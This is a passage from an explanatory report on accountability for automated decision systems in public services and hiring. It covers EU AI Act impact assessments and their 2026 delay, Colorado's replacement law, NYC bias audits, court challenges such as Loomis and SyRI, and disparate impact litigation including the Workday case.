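The fifth row would have been hard to fill in because the agency had no way to compare its analysts' decisions. An official who noticed that might have started keeping records. But Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to measure selection or error rates for any group, only to take into account the vendor's information, which should include accuracy figures.

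A deployer can also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on an existing one from the vendor. This saves work but risks the portability trap, since a vendor can't know how each agency's staff will use its scores. The deployer notifies the national regulator of the results. Article 27 does not require it to publish the full assessment, but public bodies must enter a summary in an EU database.

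### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 27 of the Act is among the postponed provisions and covers only Annex III uses, so it applies from 2 December 2027, 16 months after the original date of 2 August 2026.

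Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a bank's credit model is already in use on 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. TalentClue is a general commercial platform, so it may not count as intended for public authorities. In that case, Barcelona Activa might never have to assess an unchanged version.

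The EU justifies the delay by saying that technical standards are late and national regulators are not yet in place. *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civil-society law, objects that vendors will probably rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. It also objects that the EU changed the law without a proper impact assessment.

The evidence about readiness can support either side. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), found that many organisations developing, selling or using high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. FRA interviewed people in five fields, including employment and public benefits, according to *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026). These organisations need guidance, and in late 2025 the European Commission was still preparing its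 assessment template. But their lack of knowledge is also a reason to require assessments, and FRA itself called for timely implementation.

The amendment also changed what an assessment may contain. Previously, a fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" any data protection assessment. Now, if the data protection assessment already meets one of the obligations, the deployer can refer to it or copy the relevant part. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment but warns that this could become a shortcut. For Barcelona, a data protection assessment might describe who can read a candidate's file without covering whether analysts shortlist fewer women. The agency still can't leave that question out under the new wording, but no regulator has to approve the assessment before the agency starts using the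 system.

Assessments could also improve because deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and other data would not be enough. This lets an agency legally calculate the group error rates that an assessment needs, but does not require it to do so. Deployers relying on this permission must delete the data afterwards and may not let other parties see them, so an agency could not give the records to an outside auditor.

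### Colorado replaces assessments with individual rights

A 2024 Colorado law that never took effect would have required companies using high-risk AI to assess its impact every year, including the risk of discrimination. Businesses criticised the law's impact assessments and broad risk-management duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026, about two months before the law was due to take effect (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

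Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. From January 2027, companies must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as a decision on a job, a loan or housing. If the result is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

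These rights have limits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires human reviewers to be trained, have authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. But companies have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can correct facts but not scores or predictions. The law also excludes fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a check like the one on Universal Credit advances.

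Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Support for the second was unusually broad. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 12 witnesses in favour at a Senate hearing, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the state's technology association. Ten others, including Consumer Reports, a union and the Chamber of Commerce, asked for changes, and nobody opposed the bill outright. The summary doesn't record their reasons, but the consumer groups and businesses probably wanted different changes.

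The best argument for the new law is that it helps people directly. If a landlord's software rejects a tenant because of someone else's eviction record, the tenant can have the record corrected, while a yearly report on the software might never mention the case. But individual rights are a poor way to find unfairness between groups. A woman whom Barcelona's analysts left off a shortlist could find every fact in her file correct and still not learn that analysts shortlisted women in her salary range less often than men. A Black patient whose hospital score was too low would likewise find accurate medical costs in the record.

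Colorado could have kept both. The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because the 2024 law would have made the assessments available to the attorney general on request, not to the public.

### Who writes the assessment, and who can say no

The organisation that wants a system usually writes its assessment, and has an obvious interest in a favourable result. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, argued in 2021 that companies' desire to make money and avoid liability will make it hard for assessments to achieve their first aim, getting developers to consider harm early. But he thought assessments could still achieve a second aim, documenting choices so that policymakers can learn from them, even if companies comply only partly. His argument is good as long as somebody outside the company reads the documents. That is much more likely when they are published, as in Canada, than when they are filed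 with a regulator that may never open them.

Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued the same year that an "impact" is something institutions define and measure so that they can hold someone responsible for harm. It can therefore differ from the harm people actually suffer, much as a proxy label can differ from what it stands for. An assessment of benefit checks might record the median delay, which is easy to measure, but miss the claimants who give up and borrow their rent at high interest. Metcalf and colleagues wanted affected people to help decide what counts as an impact.

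Current rules do little to ensure that the people affected are consulted. In Canada, consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consults nobody can still earn 87% of the points and get the full deduction. In the EU, the European Commission's *Recital 96* page says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil-society organisations. Consultation is slow, and the people who turn up may not represent everyone affected, but these problems don't justify skipping it.

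Consulting people doesn't give them power over the result. Amsterdam tested Smart Check on real applicants even though the city's Participation Council had called for the project to stop.

Most assessments can't stop a project by themselves. Article 27 requires a deployer to plan what to do if harm occurs, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the system. Environmental impact statements have the same limitation, since American law requires agencies to study the harm a project may do but not to avoid it. Supporters can answer that elected officials should make the final decision and that an assessment helps them make it. Canada's 2019 rules went further by requiring ministers' approval for Level IV systems, although few systems are likely to score that high. With the 15% deduction, a project would need about 90% of all the risk points to reach Level IV.

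An agency could strengthen its assessment by stating in advance what result would end the project. Amsterdam, for example, could have committed to stopping if the model wrongly flagged one sex 20% more often than the other. If it had then calculated how many applications it needed to detect such a gap, it would have known before the pilot began that the pilot was too short.

### Do assessments change anything?

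There is very little evidence about the effects of impact assessments. No published study seems to compare similar decision systems with and without an assessment, or to show that an assessment stopped one. Colorado's first law provides no evidence because it never took effect. Even a count of abandoned projects would be hard to interpret, since an agency may drop a bad idea before writing anything down, or cancel a project because of its cost.

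The closest evidence comes from privacy. In 2008, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how two American departments, both planning to put radio chips in travel documents, handled a legal duty to assess the privacy risks of new technology. The Department of Homeland Security took the duty much more seriously than the State Department did. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this partly to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff, some independence and a senior official in charge. Two cases can't establish the cause, and privacy is easier to assess than fairness. But the difference suggests that a government introducing impact assessments should spend at least as much effort on who carries them out as on the questionnaire.

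## Who answers when a system fails

An impact assessment can name the official in charge of a system, but that does little for people the system has harmed unless someone can make the official explain what happened. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined *accountability* in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

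*Transparency* only makes information available. An agency that publishes its error rates is transparent, but it isn't accountable for them if nobody can demand a reason or order a change. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a company can meet it without explaining much. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which compares challenges to automated decisions, lists a $365,000 settlement paid by the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software had screened out older applicants. No trial established who had set the age limits or why.

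### One rejection, four parties

Suppose a 57-year-old woman applies for a job in New York. A vendor's software scores her 61 out of 100, the employer interviews only people who score at least 70, and a recruiter sends her a rejection. An outside auditor had tested the software a few months earlier. If she asks why she was rejected, each party can pass the question on:

| Party | What it controls | Who can question it | Its answer |
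|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Training data, outcome label, scores | Mainly its customers | The employer chose the threshold |
| Employer (the deployer) | Purchase, threshold, weight given to the score | Applicants, regulators, courts | An independent auditor tested the software |
| Recruiter | Whether to override a score | The employer | Her score was too low |
| Auditor | Tests and report | The client | The law doesn't require results by age |

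All four answers can be true. The recruiter is in the worst position because she has the least control over the software but is the only person the applicant has dealt with. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In DWP's blind reviews, an employee who doesn't know that the model picked a request can't tell the claimant why DWP checked it.

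The deployer should answer to the applicant for the whole process because it decided to use the software, set the threshold and instructed the recruiter. It can also use its contract to demand information from the vendor. The vendor should still answer for the data and the label, which the deployer usually can't inspect.

### What vendors tell public agencies

A deployer can't explain a system without information from its vendor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors tell American state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, data and performance. The researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials.

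Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. But 21 of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test. Twenty-two of the FactSheets disclosed little or nothing useful about training data.

Some vendors were reluctant to answer because they feared that competitors would obtain their responses through freedom of information requests. Others couldn't answer because they had built their products on another company's language model and had never seen its training data. Many vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise. In its own review, the coalition mainly checks that vendors have completed the form.

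Two vendors' responses show how responsibility for errors gets lost. One wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case", and the other that it manages bias through mandatory human review. Both statements may be accurate, but they leave the agency to find and correct the errors without the information it needs.

The FactSheets covered products such as chatbots and tools for reviewing building permits, so vendors of risk scores might disclose more or less information. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and relying on independent audits or trials for evidence of quality. An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can still make error rates at a stated threshold a condition of purchase.

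### Can a human reviewer answer for the software?

Many governments try to keep someone responsible by requiring human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that staff must be free to depart from a recommendation, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

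Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They struggle to tell good predictions from bad ones, and they may follow bad advice or override good advice. Second, the policies make flawed tools easier to defend. An agency can justify adopting a questionable system by saying that a person will catch its errors, then blame that person for the errors that get through.

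One reply is that human oversight sometimes works, as it did when Allegheny County's call screeners resisted faulty scores. A human reviewer can also hear facts that aren't in the data, such as a claimant's explanation for an unusual bank payment. If agencies dropped the requirement for human oversight and kept the software, claimants would lose the chance to explain.

The reply shows that Green's first point isn't true of every system, but it doesn't justify assuming that oversight works where nobody has tested it. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that staff can oversee it as proposed, and then to submit that evidence for public approval. He isn't asking for full automation.

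An agency could collect some of this evidence cheaply by mixing 50 closed cases that it knows the software got wrong into a training exercise and counting how many errors its staff catch. If they caught 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. Staff may be more careful in an exercise than at the end of a long day, so the real rate could be lower, but a poor result would still be a clear warning.

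### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City tried to make employers answer for their hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain "automated employment decision tools" to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The *impact ratio*, a form of disparate impact ratio, is each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.80. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool.

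The calculation omits age and disability. It also doesn't test whether the tool picks suitable people. In a large sample, even a tool that scored applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

A ratio measured at the median can also hide a disparity at the employer's own threshold. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, for a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 90, and 80 of the men and 20 of the women do, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25.

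For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job as one audit. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has brought a complaint involving the hiring company HireVue, but the team published its data so that others can check the results.

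In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.80. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. If an audit contains 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.80, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be.

Missing data make many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out. Suppose there were 50 applicants of unknown sex in addition to the 100 men and 100 women above, and all 50 were women. If none of them advanced, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If all of them advanced, the ratio would be 1.20. Calculated this way, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge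 that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing people resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

The data may not come from the employer that publishes the audit. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance also appears to merge different positions. If one job has a ratio of 0.50 for women and another has a ratio of 0.50 for men, the combined ratio can be 1. Auditors may also use "test data" when there aren't enough real records, as 16% of the reports did. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results have no connection to how the tool treats real applicants.

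Some of this variation comes from the rules. They largely let the auditor decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

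### When a missing report is not a breach

Most employers published neither an audit report nor a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers as if applying for jobs. They found audit reports for 18 employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%).

It is tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers without a report broke the law, but the researchers explain why nobody can tell. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, only some of which would be breaches:

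| Possible reason | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It notifies applicants by email or post | Not for the notice, but the audit summary must be public |
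| It put the report somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count employers that complied but not those that broke the law, so the number of breaches could be anywhere from 0 to 373.

The third reason gives employers the most room to avoid an audit. Where an employer combines a score with other criteria, the law generally applies only if the score counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule human conclusions. If an employer gives the score a weight of 40% and interviews and experience 30% each, the law covers the tool. A second employer that uses the same software and also gives the score 40%, but gives interviews 45% and experience 15%, may need no audit.

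Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.80 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more than the fines.

Enforcement depends on complaints, yet applicants often don't know that software has screened them. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller said in a statement, reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that DCWP had trouble identifying breaches when employers disclosed nothing.

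*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's site, gives some of the audit's figures. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. DCWP received two complaints in two years, and only three of 12 test calls about the law reached the right place. The auditors' findings aren't legal rulings, but they are much better evidence of unnoticed breaches than a count of missing reports.

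DCWP promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. The city has a similar problem with its own software because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

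New York's law has made public some impact ratios that only the companies would otherwise have seen. To hold employers accountable, the city would also need to know which of them use the tools. It should therefore require all employers above a certain size to declare what software they use in hiring, even if they think the law doesn't cover them.

### Courts without error rates

Courts can demand explanations and impose consequences, which makes them strong forums in Bovens's sense. But judges have often had to rule on automated systems without knowing how accurate those systems were.

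In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his COMPAS scores before sentencing him. Loomis had argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret. The court had validation studies from other places and knew of ProPublica's analysis, published a few weeks earlier, but nobody had tested COMPAS on a Wisconsin population. It allowed judges to keep using the scores as long as a score didn't determine the sentence and judges received written warnings about the secrecy, the missing Wisconsin study and the concerns about race. The court relied on the kind of human oversight that Green doubts, and Northpointe, which wasn't a party to the case, didn't have to explain its method.

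Four years later, a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked official records to flag people at higher risk of benefit or tax fraud. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, so this court had no error rates either. The government had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, but the court could not check whether it was biased against poor people or migrants. In February 2020, the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. The state did not appeal.

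The Wisconsin court held the missing evidence against the defendant, while the court in The Hague held it against the state. The Dutch approach is better for accountability, because an agency that will lose if it can't explain its system has a reason to test it. This approach could also stop a system that works well, but the agency can avoid that by producing the evidence.

A South African case needed less statistical evidence because the fault was in a rule that anyone could understand. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with almost no income. The government checked applicants' income with automated searches of bank accounts and official databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money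 held for someone else. People could apply and appeal only online.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The drop doesn't show how many rejections were wrong, because the rules had changed and some people's incomes may have risen. But the government had estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group, so the grant was reaching at most 31% of them. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

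### How group statistics gain legal force

American employment law gives error rates and selection rates a more direct role. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, an applicant can challenge a practice because of its effect on a group, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main law against job discrimination, in 1991. Once the applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. Applicants can therefore use statistics to make an employer justify a practice, which they can rarely do by complaining about one rejection.

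A ratio of selection rates isn't enough on its own, because the sample may be too small. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. With ten times as many people and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. In a huge sample, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, as it is when a million men advance at a rate of 10.0% and a million women at 9.9%, a ratio of 0.99. Courts therefore need to consider both the size of a gap and the strength of the evidence for it.

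A lawsuit against the software company Workday is testing whether the doctrine applies to vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the screening to it. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

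Neither ruling found that the software was biased. The judge had Mobley's account of his rejections, including one that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. She did not have selection rates by age or race, which the applicants hope to get from Workday and its customers. *Beyond Explanation* listed the case as ongoing in March 2026, with partial access to the evidence. It also reports that Uber and Lyft drivers who challenged automated deactivations got no access and lost because of arbitration agreements.

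Applicants now have less help from the federal government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, then decided to close pending cases that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own.

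None of these steps repealed the 1991 law, so private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue. But a commission investigator can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while a rejected applicant usually knows only that she was rejected. Without federal investigators, fewer applicants will learn that they have a case. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) describes the same difficulty in health care, where enforcement depends on individual complaints but the harm may be visible only in statistics about many patients.

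### A question in Parliament

British law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination, and a benefit claimant using it would need figures that DWP holds. In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked about referrals by AI models and requested the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, such as age, sex, race and disability.

The minister's reply of 22 October, as recorded by Spencer and Greenwood, contained no such rates. After denying that models refer claims directly for fraud investigation, the minister listed other measures, including an extension of Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. Four weeks later, according to IBTimes UK, DWP was testing a model for these reviews.

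The answer and the test don't contradict each other. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a review doesn't begin as a fraud investigation, although it may uncover fraud or show that DWP has been underpaying someone. The test may also have started after the minister replied. But the narrow wording gave Spencer no information about models that select people for other kinds of checks, such as the one for advances.

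In Bovens's terms, Parliament could question DWP but had nothing to base a judgement on. The department can produce at least some of these figures, because it has already compared how often the advances model flags UK and non-UK nationals. It should do the same for the new model during the test. If the model eventually covered a million claimants in each of two groups, a gap of one percentage point in selection rates would mean 10,000 more reviews for one group than the other.

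MPs could also ask more broadly how many people any model has selected for any kind of check, and what share of them had their payments changed as a result. They could ask for both figures by age, sex, ethnicity and disability, along with the number of people whose group is unknown.

### Who set the objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should question what a system is for before measuring its error rates and selection rates. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest the results. Otherwise, they warn, an institution can turn a political choice into a technical target and present a good audit result as proof that the choice was fair, which they call "bias laundering". In the hospital case, asking who had chosen medical costs as the label, and why, might have exposed the problem before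 the tool ranked any patients.

An agency that doesn't own its records may be unable to switch off a bad system without losing them, so Ragnedda and Ruiu want contracts to cover changing vendors and shutting a system down. They also want auditors to check that people can reach an official with the power to correct a decision. The South African grant would have done badly on that test because applicants could appeal only online, and they often had little money for data or a phone.

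The main objection to auditors judging a system's objective is that choosing the objective is a political matter. Elected officials, whom voters can remove, should decide whether a city looks for benefit fraud and how much intrusion is acceptable. Auditors are unelected, and if one rejected a policy and called this a technical finding, that would be a form of the laundering that Ragnedda and Ruiu criticise.

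The objection is right that elected officials should decide, but they often approve only a broad aim, such as reducing fraud, while a vendor or a data team chooses the label, the threshold and the weight given to each kind of error. Elections are also a weak form of accountability for people whom a benefit office or a child protection agency is investigating, because they are usually a small and unpopular minority. The Dutch parliament passed the law behind SyRI, and a court had to protect the people in the neighbourhoods where the government used it.

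An auditor can ask about the system's objective without overruling anyone. The auditor can report who chose it, which alternatives they considered, and which groups the errors affect. If no elected official ever discussed the choice, the auditor can tell the council and leave the decision to its members.
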